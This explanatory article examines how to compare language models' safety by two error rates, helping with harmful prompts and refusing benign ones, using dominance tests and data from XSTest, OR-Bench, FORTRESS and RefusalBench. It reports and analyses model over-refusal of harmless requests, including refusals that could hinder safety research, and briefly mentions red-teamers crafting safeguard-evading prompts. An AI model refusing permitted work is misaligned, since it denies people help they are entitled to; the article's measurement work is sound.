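# Dominance Tests for Comparing the Safety of Language Models on Harmful and Benign Prompts

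## Why does comparing the safety of two models take two rates?

A large language model is a program that answers written requests. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions for making poison, and to help with the rest. A trained model may still make two kinds of error. It may help with a request it should have refused, or it may refuse a harmless one because the wording sounds dangerous. Researchers call the second error over-refusal, false refusal or exaggerated safety.

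Refusal tests measure two errors, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and people use the results to claim that one model is safer than another. If each model does better on one error, that claim depends on how much each error matters. A dominance test avoids weighing the errors, because model A counts as safer than model B only if A helps with harmful requests less often and refuses harmless ones no more often.

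### From answers to error rates

The tester sends the model each prompt in a fixed list of harmful and benign prompts and saves the answers. A judge then labels each answer as help or refusal, and the tester counts the labels to get the error rates.

Most of the difficulty is in labelling the answers. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled them by hand in *XSTest*, with two annotations per prompt, because refusals take many forms, which differ from model to model. They also tried a keyword search that treats openings such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, but it mislabelled GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster because the reply opened with condolences. A keyword search can also miss harmful answers, since a model may refuse at first and then carry out the request in its second paragraph, as Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTRESS*. Many newer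 tests therefore use another language model as the judge.

Some answers fit neither label. A model may warn that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then list ways to pass the time there. Röttger and colleagues label this a partial refusal and report it separately. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) counts answers that offer an alternative in place of what the user wanted as refusals, and labels them "indirect refusals". Every two-way count depends on how such mixed answers are classified, so a reader who compares rates from two tests should check that both classify them the same way.

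Each prompt is either harmful or benign, and each answer counts as either help or refusal, so there are four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the number of prompts in each cell.

| | Model helps | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | *a*: harmful compliance (error) | *b*: correct refusal |
| **Benign prompt** | *c*: correct help | *d*: benign refusal (error) |

Each row gives one error rate:

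Harmful compliance rate = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Benign refusal rate = *d* / (*c* + *d*)

Lower is better for both. The two rates have no prompts in common, so neither can be worked out from the other.

The harmful compliance rate is misleading on its own, because a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score of zero even though it is useless. The benign refusal rate is also misleading alone, since a model can get a perfect score by obeying every request, including harmful ones.

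### Youden's J

One way to catch both of these degenerate models is to subtract one refusal rate from the other. The result is Youden's J:

J = *b* / (*a* + *b*) − *d* / (*c* + *d*) = 1 − harmful compliance rate − benign refusal rate

W. J. Youden proposed the index J in 1950 for rating medical tests. A harmful prompt corresponds to a sick patient, and a refusal corresponds to a positive test result. J equals 1 for a model that makes no errors. It equals 0 for a model that refuses harmful and benign prompts equally often, including one that refuses everything or one that refuses nothing. It is negative for a model that refuses benign prompts more often than harmful ones.

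J improves on a single error rate, but it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Suppose two models are tested on 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts. The first helps with 20 harmful prompts and refuses 25 benign ones, so both of its error rates are 10%. The second helps with 4 harmful prompts (2%) and refuses 45 benign ones (18%). Both models have a J of 0.80, but a company worried about misuse would want the second, while a school that needs direct answers to history questions might well want the first.

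The index also fixes how much weight each kind of error gets. Youden wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that this holds only when half of the population is sick. J divides each kind of error by the size of its own group, so a single error in the smaller group weighs more. If a quarter of the people tested are sick, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms. Similarly, if one request in a thousand were harmful, choosing a model by its J would mean treating one harmful answer as equal to 999 wrongful refusals. Someone might accept that weighting, but it should be chosen deliberately, and under J it depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Reporting the two rates separately does not impose a weighting.

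### How researchers build the prompt sets

Cui and colleagues note that prompts drawn at random from ordinary datasets produce very few refusals, because over-refusal happens near the border between safe and unsafe. Test builders therefore write benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the published sets differ mainly in how they create this resemblance.

Röttger and colleagues first wrote 250 safe questions for XSTest by hand, each a single English sentence, in ten types of 25. Each type can seem unsafe for a different reason. Some questions use a word with a second, violent meaning, some describe violence inside a video game, and others ask for private details of a fictional character. They then made the smallest edits that would turn safe questions into unsafe ones. This gave 200 unsafe prompts rather than 250, because in the types about discrimination and privacy one unsafe prompt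 serves as the contrast for two safe ones. They present the unsafe prompts as a check on the benign results and say they are not a full test of safety. A low harmful compliance rate on XSTest is therefore fairly weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that a model refuses short, openly harmful questions.

OR-Bench works in the opposite direction, using a language model to turn harmful prompts into benign ones. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts for each of ten categories, including privacy, self-harm and violence. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each seed into five prompts that should be safe but might still trigger a refusal. One of the examples they gave the model turns a question about breaking into a house into a request for help from someone who has lost their own house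 keys. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewrite was benign. If they voted that it wasn't, a model without safety moderation answered the prompt and the three models judged the answer.

About 80,000 rewritten prompts passed the vote. Those that failed went to the harmful side, and the published toxic set has about 600 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of the passing prompts (1,319 in the version that two experts later checked), each refused by at least three large recent models. Using the subset saves time and money, but its refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard subset. The paper warns that the subset amplifies the problem of over-refusal.

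FORTRESS has a narrower and more serious scope, covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Knight and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, employed red teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points. The red teamers wrote 500 public prompts that use tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and a benign twin on a similar topic for each one. While writing, they probed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers in roughly equal shares, since prompts tuned against one company's models would put that company at a disadvantage. The researchers also keep a separate set private so that it does not leak into training data.

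Each harmful prompt in FORTRESS has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer names specific ingredients. Three language models vote on every question, and the share of "yes" results is the harm score for that answer. The "average risk score" is the average over all 500 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. It differs from a harmful compliance rate because it doesn't show how often a model gives harmful help. Suppose one model earns a "yes" on half of the questions for every prompt, while another earns a "yes" on all of the questions for half of the prompts and on none for the rest. Both score 50, although the first gave some harmful help every time and the second only half the time. For benign prompts, FORTRESS reports a plain refusal rate, with a single, cheaper model as the judge.

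The newest of these sets deals only with biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 bundles of three prompts, 141 in all. Within a bundle the task stays nearly the same, for example designing a molecule that binds to a given protein, and the protein changes:

- In the benign version it is an ordinary human protein.
- In the borderline version it belongs to a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.
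- In the dual-use version it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge serves both research and attack.

Each model answers every prompt five times. Three judge models rate the answers on a five-step scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, and no usable content. The refusal rates count both direct and indirect refusals.

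What counts as harmful is less clear here than in the other sets. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose, and the paper concedes that its data cannot settle whether refusing them is right. It therefore adds 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse, with every defensive or medical purpose removed, and withholds their wording from the public. J can then be computed with either the dual-use prompts or the 15 added prompts as the harmful group. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, J is 0.064 with the dual-use prompts and 0.889 with the 15, using the same benign refusal rate.

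The name RefusalBench can cause confusion because, as *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026) notes, Muhamed and colleagues also have a benchmark with that name. Theirs tests whether a model declines to answer when the documents it has to rely on are flawed or incomplete, and is unrelated to biology or harmful requests.

### Two meanings of "paired"

Researchers use the word "paired" for two different features of a test, and a set can have one without the other.

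Prompts can be paired in the sense that a harmful prompt has a benign twin. XSTest contains a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and its unsafe contrast replaces the process with a person. The two questions share nearly all their words, so a model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill", while a model that refuses only the unsafe one is responding to what the question is about. The twins in FORTRESS match more loosely. One benign prompt asks for an account of the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston, and its harmful partner asks for the robbery to be restaged against modern security systems. In its final form, OR-Bench has harmful and benign prompts in the same ten categories but doesn't pair individual prompts.

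In the other meaning, the models are paired because both answer exactly the same prompts. All four sets allow this. AIMS's *XSTest* page, from a Stanford lab, holds 81 models' individual answers to the same 450 prompts. A tester can use such records to find the prompts on which two models differ, which totals don't show. Weidener and colleagues did this for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Using the majority of five answers to each prompt, they found 23 prompts that version 4.7 refused and version 4.6 did not, and none that only version 4.6 refused. If the two versions had answered different prompts, part of any gap between them could have come from the prompts.

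When comparing two models, using the same prompts for both matters far more than using twins. Without a common list, neither error rate is directly comparable between the models. Twins mainly help explain a rate, by showing whether a model responds to the topic or to the request, but the two rates don't preserve that information. For example, if a model refuses both prompts in 50 of 100 twin pairs and answers both in the other 50, its harmful compliance rate and its benign refusal rate are both 50%. A model that handles 50 pairs correctly and gets the other 50 backwards, helping with the harmful prompt and refusing the benign one, has the same two rates. Only the pair-by-pair results show that the first model never distinguishes between twins, while the second always does but is wrong on half the pairs.

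## When does one model dominate another?

Model A has a harmful compliance rate, *h*(A), and a benign refusal rate, *r*(A). Model B's rates are *h*(B) and *r*(B). Lower is better for all four. Three relations between A and B matter here, each stricter than the one before it.

| Relation | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance | *h*(A) ≤ *h*(B) and *r*(A) ≤ *r*(B) | A is no worse than B on either rate |
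| Dominance | Weak dominance, with *h*(A) < *h*(B) or *r*(A) < *r*(B) | A is no worse on either rate and better on at least one |
| Safety dominance | *h*(A) < *h*(B) and *r*(A) ≤ *r*(B) | A gives harmful help less often and refuses no more of the benign prompts |

Dominance and safety dominance differ only when two models tie on harmful compliance. Suppose A and B both help with 5% of harmful prompts, while A refuses 8% of benign prompts and B refuses 12%. A dominates B and is the better choice, but it would be odd to call A safer, because both models help with the same share of harmful prompts.

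Papers define dominance differently when two models tie on one rate. The idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest transactions. Researchers plot each classifier's rate of correct alarms against its rate of false alarms on an ROC graph. If a refusal counts as an alarm, the correct alarm rate is 1 − *h* and the false alarm rate is *r*. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, count one point as better than another if it has more correct alarms, fewer false alarms, or both. *The VOROS* (2024) requires both a lower false alarm rate and a higher correct alarm rate, so a classifier that ties on either would not dominate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, similarly keep a model on their list of best trade-offs unless another model beats it on both rates. A model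 that ties on harmful compliance but refuses more benign prompts stays on such a list, although the definition in the table would remove it. Ties are common when many models score zero on harmful compliance, so it's worth checking which definition a paper uses.

### An order with gaps

All three relations are transitive. If A is no worse than B on either rate, and B is no worse than C, then *h*(A) ≤ *h*(B) ≤ *h*(C) and *r*(A) ≤ *r*(B) ≤ *r*(C), so A is no worse than C on either rate. If any of these inequalities is strict, A is strictly better than C on that rate.

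It follows that dominance can never run in a circle. If A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A, then A would have to dominate itself, which would require a rate lower than itself. Not every sensible-looking rule passes this check. Take three models that place first, second and third on three different tests, and say that a model beats another if it does better on most of the tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
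|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Model B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Model C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose one model beats another if it does better on most of three tests. A could then beat B on tests 1 and 2, B could beat C on tests 1 and 3, and C could beat A on tests 2 and 3. Every pair has a winner, but the wins form a cycle, so the models can't be ranked. Dominance never produces such a cycle, but it leaves some pairs without a winner.

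Any two models therefore stand in one of four relations: A dominates B, B dominates A, they tie, or they are incomparable. They tie if both rates are equal, and they are incomparable if each is better on one rate. People often mistakenly treat incomparable models as tied because neither dominates the other.

Improving one model slightly can show whether two models are tied or incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general argument, with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. With error rates, the test requires no intuition. Two models that both have rates of 10% and 10% are tied, and if one model's harmful compliance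 falls to 9%, it dominates the other. Of the two models that shared a J of 0.80, one has both rates at 10% and the other has 2% harmful compliance and 18% benign refusals. Lowering the first model's harmful compliance to 9% leaves them incomparable.

Philosophers disagree about whether any two options are incommensurable or only seem so because people lack information or use vague words. The dominance test does not depend on the answer. Here, "incomparable" means only that two models cannot be ranked by the two rates without weights. Someone who knows exactly how much each error matters can still rank them.

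Incomparability also differs from a tie in that it is not transitive. A may be incomparable with B, and B with C, while A dominates C. *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (Sankaran, Karlsson and Bientinesi, 2024) describes this problem for computer programs ranked by running time. It treats two programs as incomparable when the ranges of their measured times overlap, and ideally such programs would share a rank. But a fast program and a slow one whose ranges don't overlap may both overlap with a third. Giving all three the same rank hides a real difference in speed, but any other ranking separates programs that the measurements cannot separate. The paper concludes that such data allow several reasonable rankings. A numbered league table of language models has the same defect whenever some models are incomparable, because it must give every model a rank.

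### Why dominance needs no agreement on weights

Suppose someone does want a single figure for each model. They choose a weight *u* for harmful compliance and a weight *v* for benign refusals, neither of them negative, and add up the total cost:

Cost of A = *u* · *h*(A) + *v* · *r*(A)

Youden's J is the case where *u* and *v* are equal, because the sum of the two error rates is 1 − J. Other people will choose other weights. Dominance is related to all of these choices at once:

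**A is at least as good as B on both rates exactly when A has no higher total cost than B under every choice of non-negative weights.**

The proof takes two steps, one for each direction.

1. Suppose A is no worse on either rate. Multiplying by a non-negative weight preserves an inequality, so *u* · *h*(A) ≤ *u* · *h*(B) and *v* · *r*(A) ≤ *v* · *r*(B). Adding these shows that A's total cost is no higher.
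2. Suppose A's total cost is no higher under any weights. Then it is no higher with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which gives *h*(A) ≤ *h*(B). It is also no higher with *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, which gives *r*(A) ≤ *r*(B).

Few people would ignore one error entirely, as each of the two extreme weightings in step 2 does, but the result doesn't depend on those extremes. If A is worse than B on one rate by any amount, a large enough weight on that rate gives A the higher weighted error, even if the other error keeps some weight. For the two models that shared a J of 0.80, the ranking switches at equal weights.

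The two stricter relations can also be stated in terms of weighted error. A dominates B exactly when A has strictly lower weighted error under every weighting that gives both errors positive weight. A safety-dominates B exactly when A has strictly lower weighted error under every weighting that gives harmful compliance positive weight, including those that give refusals zero weight. So if A safety-dominates B, even someone who cares only about harm must judge A better.

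The weights can also absorb facts about how people use a model. Provost and Fawcett compute the expected cost of a classifier from how common each kind of case is and how much each mistake costs. Translated to refusals, with *p* for the share of requests that are harmful, the expected cost per request is

*p* · (cost of one harmful answer) · *h* + (1 − *p*) · (cost of one wrongful refusal) · *r*

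This is the same sum as before, with *u* and *v* each made of two parts. In Provost and Fawcett's example, there are five ordinary cases for every one that should raise an alarm. If both mistakes are equally bad, the false alarm rate gets five times the weight of the miss rate. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate gets five times the weight, and a different classifier comes out best. Their application was fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes from month to month. A developer knows similarly little in advance about who will use a language model and for what. If one model dominates another, the developer can choose between them without knowing any of this.

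The idea of dominance is older than its use on classifiers. Standard expected utility theory assumes that a rational person can rank any two options, an assumption called completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, found this assumption "very dubious". Without it, a set of scoring functions can replace a single one, and one option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set scores it at least as high. Dominance has this form, with a set that contains every weighting of the two errors. Step 2 of the proof shows that two functions would be enough, the harmful compliance rate and the benign refusal rate.

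The proof assumes that the rates measured on the test also hold in use, and that all errors of one kind are equally bad. If A gives harmful help less often than B but its harmful answers are far more dangerous, A may dominate B on the rates and still do more damage.

### Five open-weight models

Knight and colleagues publish overall scores for five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). They did not use these models while writing the FORTRESS prompts, so the prompts were not tuned against them. The scores below are theirs; the counts of refused prompts and the dominance comparisons are calculated here from their table. The average risk score replaces the harmful compliance rate. It measures something slightly different, as explained above, but lower is still better, which is all a dominance comparison requires.

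| Model | Average risk score | Benign refusal rate | Benign prompts refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00% | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20% | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.40% | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.00% | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.60% | 3 |

(The abstract of the paper gives DeepSeek R1's refusal rate as 0.06%, but one refusal in 500 is already 0.2%, so this must be a misprint.)

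The rows run from the lowest risk to the highest, so a model dominates one further down if it also refuses no more benign prompts. The figures in the refusal column nearly always fall from top to bottom, and each fall means that the two models are incomparable. The only rise is from Llama 3.1 70B to Mixtral, so Llama 3.1 70B dominates Mixtral, and this is the only one of the ten pairs (10%) that dominance orders. Llama 3.1 70B also has the lower risk score, so it safety-dominates Mixtral too.

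In the diagram, a line joins a model to one that it dominates:

```
Llama 3.1 405B    Llama 3.1 70B    Qwen 2.5 72B    DeepSeek R1
                        |
                  Mixtral 8x22B
```

The four models in the top row form the undominated set. Incomparable can't mean tied, because the diagram shows Mixtral and Llama 3.1 70B as both incomparable with Qwen, yet Llama 3.1 70B dominates Mixtral.

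Qwen refuses fewer than half as many benign prompts as Mixtral, but its risk score is 0.16 points higher, so neither model dominates the other. Over 500 prompts, that difference totals 80 points, which one answer could account for by earning a "yes" on four of its five rubric questions instead of none. Llama 3.1 70B refuses six benign prompts and Qwen refuses five. With one refusal fewer, Llama 3.1 70B would also dominate Qwen. Differences this small could easily be noise, and the same five models might also compare differently within a single domain, such as terrorism or weapons.

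A model can be undominated and still perform badly. DeepSeek R1 has the highest risk score of all 26 models, but it is undominated because none of the other four undominated models refuses as few benign prompts. Similarly, a model that refuses everything, or one that obeys everything, can be dominated only by a model that also scores zero on the same error.

It would also be wrong to read the diagram as two ranks. Sankaran and colleagues describe a method that ranks each item by the length of the longest chain above it, which here would put four models in first place and Mixtral in second. That ranking implies that DeepSeek R1 did better than Mixtral, which the scores don't support because R1's risk score is almost 18 points higher. Mixtral is in second place only because Llama 3.1 70B beats it on both scores. Without Llama 3.1 70B, none of the remaining four models would dominate another,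 and all four would share first place.

An undominated model may still not be the best choice under any weighting of risk and refusals. Suppose a model's loss is a weighted sum of its risk score and refusal rate. Qwen has a lower loss than Llama 3.1 70B only if a point of refusals weighs at least 68 times as much as a point of risk, but DeepSeek R1 has a lower loss than Qwen once that ratio exceeds about 44. One of the other two therefore beats Qwen at every weighting. An operator could also do better than Qwen by sending 40% of requests at random to DeepSeek R1 and the rest to Llama 3.1 70B. The expected risk score would be 59.41 and the expected refusal rate 0.96%, both lower than Qwen's. Provost and Fawcett use this geometry to discard classifiers. They draw the tightest convex boundary around all the points on the ROC graph, and only classifiers on its upper left edge can have the lowest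 loss under some weighting of the errors. That leaves three of the five models here, but the result depends on the assumption that loss is a weighted sum of the rates. Dominance holds for any measure of loss that never falls when an error rate rises.

### Is refusing a harmless request a safety problem at all?

A serious objection to the whole approach is that safety is about preventing harm, and a model that won't explain how to kill a Python process harms nobody. The refusal is annoying and makes the model less useful, but a car that can't go faster than 50 kilometres an hour is annoying too, and people would still call it safer than one that can. On this view, the safer model is the one that complies with harmful prompts less often, and a test that also looks at benign refusals mixes usefulness into a question about safety.

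Much of the field treats refusing benign prompts as a problem of helpfulness rather than safety. *FalseReject* (2025) uses the same kind of score to measure safety on toxic prompts and helpfulness on benign ones. Al Hasan and Biswas write that a high benign refusal rate reduces a model's utility "without improving safety". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls Meta's Llama 405B "significantly safer" than a competing system while noting that its false refusal rate is slightly higher. Under the definitions above, the two models are incomparable.

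The most developed example is the grading system in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), designed for the industry association MLCommons. A system's grade depends on the percentage of its answers that violate the benchmark's standard. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system with a reference score, taken from the two best-scoring models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). "Very Good" means at most half as many violations as the reference, and "Poor" means at least three times as many. Refusing benign prompts doesn't affect the grade, so a system that refused every prompt should earn "Excellent". This is defensible for a benchmark meant to measure resistance to dangerous prompts. But one purpose of the top-level grade is to help non-technical people decide whether to buy or release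 a system, and this makes the omission harder to defend, since a buyer surely wants to know if the product works.

The objection affects only the pairs of models that the dominance test does not rank. The objector, who ranks models by harmful compliance alone, has chosen the weights *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. Safety dominance requires agreement under those weights too, so whenever A safety-dominates B, the objector also says that A is safer. For the five FORTRESS models, the objector can rank all ten pairs using the risk column, and agrees with the test about Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral.

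#### What a low harm rate can mean

A model's harmful compliance rate depends both on how well it tells harmful requests from benign ones and on how ready it is to refuse in general. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Applied here, the theory treats a model as if it gave every request a danger score and refused those above a cut-off. Harmful requests tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. A model can reduce its harmful compliance by separating the groups better or just by lowering the cut-off, but lowering the cut-off also makes it refuse more benign requests.

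Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the standard formulas to refusals:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of benign requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. *d′* is the distance between the two groups of requests, and *c* is the position of the cut-off. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

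In the earlier pair of invented models, the one that helps with 10% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of benign ones has a *d′* of 2.56. If it lowered its cut-off until it helped with only 2% of harmful requests, the formulas predict that it would refuse about 31% of benign ones. The other model helps with 2% of harmful requests but refuses only 18% of benign ones, and its *d′* is 2.97. It is therefore both more cautious and better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it had refused 31% of benign requests, its low harm rate would have come from caution alone, so the benign refusal rate is needed to distinguish the two cases.

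Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the size of each effect in practice. They gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. The prompts came in eight families, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, and at three levels of detail. Models differed greatly in both *d′* and *c*, but changing the system prompt mostly moved the cut-off. All 13 models were readier to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse. The average *c* fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed, while *d′* barely changed (2.36 to 2.41). An operator can therefore lower a model's harm rate by changing the system prompt, without making the model better at recognising harm.

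The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Ten of the models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but the three most advanced, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the answers, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final label 69% of the time. About a third of all answers were requests for clarification, which counted as not refusing. A model that responded to a bomb-making request by asking about its purpose would therefore have scored a miss, although it gave no harmful help. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that *d′* describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure whether a model can recognise harm.

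How far a low harm rate reflects mere caution seems to depend a lot on which models and prompts a study uses. If models differed only in caution, those that complied with fewer harmful prompts would always refuse more benign ones. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 open-weight models (−0.03). One of their models, Airavata, refused 41% of benign prompts on OR-Bench and still produced unsafe content for 12% of the toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1% on both. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also reports a correlation near zero (−0.10) across 72 models giving instructions to a health care robot. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.82. This would make sense if models from the same developer separate harmful from benign requests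 about equally well and differ mainly in caution, though each family had only seven models. In contrast to the two broad surveys, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier result that found a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal across 32 systems.

#### What each side must concede

The objector can accept all of this and reply that a low cut-off still reduces the harmful help users get. This is correct, so signal detection theory does not refute the objection, but it does limit what the objector can claim. A lower harm rate shows that one model, with its current instructions, gives less harmful help on these prompts, but not that the developer has built a model that handles danger better, or that the advantage would remain under a different system prompt. The objector must also accept that the safest possible model is one that refuses everything, so being safer is not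 enough to make a model the one to use.

A refusal can also make people less safe. Knight and colleagues point out that over-refusal could hinder tools meant to reduce threats to national security. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines requests to run troubling experiments on AI models, and rates how much each refusal would set back safety research. The rating is high in two of the settings, but only one of the five models, Kimi, ever declined or altered a request in them, and it did so less than 1% of the time. Still, someone who defines safety as less harm can't rule out that some refusals of legitimate requests cause harm.

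Defenders of dominance have more to concede, because most benign refusals on these tests concern usefulness, not safety. Nobody is in danger because a model won't describe a 1950 robbery. The condition on refusals is meant to stop a developer from achieving a low harm rate through blanket caution, and to produce verdicts that people with different priorities can share. Neither purpose makes it part of what the word "safe" means. The condition can also be very strict. Llama 3.1 405B has a risk score of 22.65 against Mixtral's 60.41, but it refuses 13 more of the 500 benign prompts. To prefer Mixtral, someone would have to consider a percentage point of refusals more than 14 times as bad as a point of risk. Dominance still leaves the pair unranked, and a reader who took that to mean the two models are about equally safe would be badly misled.

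## How many published rankings survive a dominance test?

A ranking of *n* models without ties orders *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 10 for five models and 496 for 32. The test counts the pairs in which one model dominates the other. The order of these pairs doesn't depend on how the two errors are weighted.

The dominance test rarely reverses the order of two models in a published ranking. If A dominates B, then A has the higher J, and its harmful compliance rate is no higher than B's. A ranking by J therefore never contradicts dominance, and a ranking by harm alone can do so only when two models tie on harm. But these rankings include many pairs in which neither model dominates the other.

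A typical case is a Stanford lab's page on the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, which ranks 26 models by the share of 300 prompts, half benign and half toxic, that each one handles correctly. Because the halves are equal, this gives the same order as J. The last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.72 and Claude 3 Opus scores 0.59. In the paper's fuller results, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts 38% of toxic prompts and refuses 13% of the hard benign ones, while Claude 3 Opus accepts 2% and refuses 91%. Someone who mainly fears misuse would rank Claude 3 Opus higher.

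None of the four sources counts dominated pairs, so the counts below are new calculations from their published figures. They use point estimates (the rates exactly as printed), so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is enough to decide a pair. Many of the differences between rates could be due to chance.

### Counts from four tables

The first table comes from Cui and colleagues, who tested 32 models released in 2023 and 2024. Harmful compliance is the share of toxic prompts that a model accepts, and benign refusal is the share of hard benign prompts that it refuses. Dominance orders 70 of the 496 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo accounts for 13 of them, because it accepts only 3.5% of toxic prompts and refuses only 12.7% of hard benign ones. The eleven undominated models differ widely. Claude 2.1 accepts no toxic prompts and refuses 99.8% of the hard benign ones, while Llama 3.1 70B accepts 30% and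 refuses 3%.

Knight and colleagues' online FORTRESS leaderboard ranks 26 models by average risk score and shows the benign refusal rate beside it. One model dominates the other in 67 of the 325 pairs, and eight models are undominated. Some neighbouring models share a rank, which ties 17 pairs. Of the remaining 308 pairs, 59 (19%) survive the dominance test.

The leaderboard also shows that a very small difference can decide whether one model dominates another. It describes the refusal rate as a share of 500 benign prompts, but each refusal would then add 0.2 points, which makes a rate such as 1.09% impossible. The rates fit a total of about 1,010, so they probably include the private prompts. On this larger set, Llama 3.1 70B refuses 1.09% and Qwen 2.5 72B refuses 1.19%, so Llama dominates Qwen. On the public set, it fell short by one refusal. OpenAI's o1 comes even closer to dominating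 Claude Sonnet 4. Its risk score is five points lower, but it refuses 5.05% of benign prompts against Claude's 5.04%. Both rates match 51 refusals, out of 1,010 prompts for o1 and 1,011 for Claude. If those are the actual counts, Claude Sonnet 4 is in the undominated set only because o1 is missing one answer.

The RefusalBench leaderboard of Weidener and colleagues lists 22 models in order of J and prints the benign refusal rate, but it doesn't print the refusal rate on the 15 dangerous prompts. That rate follows from the other two figures:

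Refusal rate on dangerous prompts = J + benign refusal rate

MiniMax M3, for example, has a J of 0.59 and refuses 21% of benign prompts, so it refuses 80% of harmful prompts and complies with the other 20%. One model dominates the other in 82 of the 231 pairs.

The fourth table comes from the May 2026 audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. They ran open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest and two collections of prompts about demographic groups, and gathered more than 7.1 million answers. Llama 3.3 70B classified each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and a second model classified them again as a check. The harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that drew unsafe compliance, so a harmless answer to a toxic prompt, such as one that corrects its premise, doesn't count as an error. The text mentions 21 models, but the results table has 22 rows. On the OR-Bench prompts,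 dominance orders 96 of the 231 pairs.

| | OR-Bench | FORTRESS leaderboard | RefusalBench leaderboard | Open-weight audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 32 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| All pairs | 496 | 325 | 231 | 231 |
| One model better on both rates | 59 | 65 | 20 | 85 |
| Tie on one rate, one model better on the other | 11 | 2 | 62 | 11 |
| Incomparable | 426 | 258 | 145 | 135 |
| Tie on both rates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
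| Ordered by dominance | 70 (14%) | 67 (21%) | 82 (35%) | 96 (42%) |
| Ordered by safety dominance | 62 (13%) | 67 (21%) | 55 (24%) | 86 (37%) |
| Undominated models | 11 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In all four tables, more than half of the model pairs are incomparable. The highest share of comparable pairs is three times the lowest, mostly because the correlation between the two error rates differs across tables.

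### The share of ordered pairs and Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that works by comparing pairs. A pair of models is concordant if the model with less harmful compliance also has fewer benign refusals. It is discordant if the model with less harmful compliance has more benign refusals. With *C* concordant pairs and *D* discordant pairs out of *N*,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*

A concordant pair is one in which one model is better on both rates, so that model dominates. A discordant pair is an incomparable one. If no two models tie on either rate, every pair is one or the other, so *C* + *D* = *N*. Substituting *D* = *N* − *C* gives τ = 2*C*/*N* − 1, and therefore

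**Share of ordered pairs = *C*/*N* = (1 + τ) / 2**

If the model that does better on one rate always does worse on the other, τ is −1 and dominance orders no pairs. If it always does better on both, τ is +1 and dominance orders every pair. If the two rates are unrelated, τ is 0 and dominance orders half of the pairs, so many pairs would go unranked even without a trade-off between the rates.

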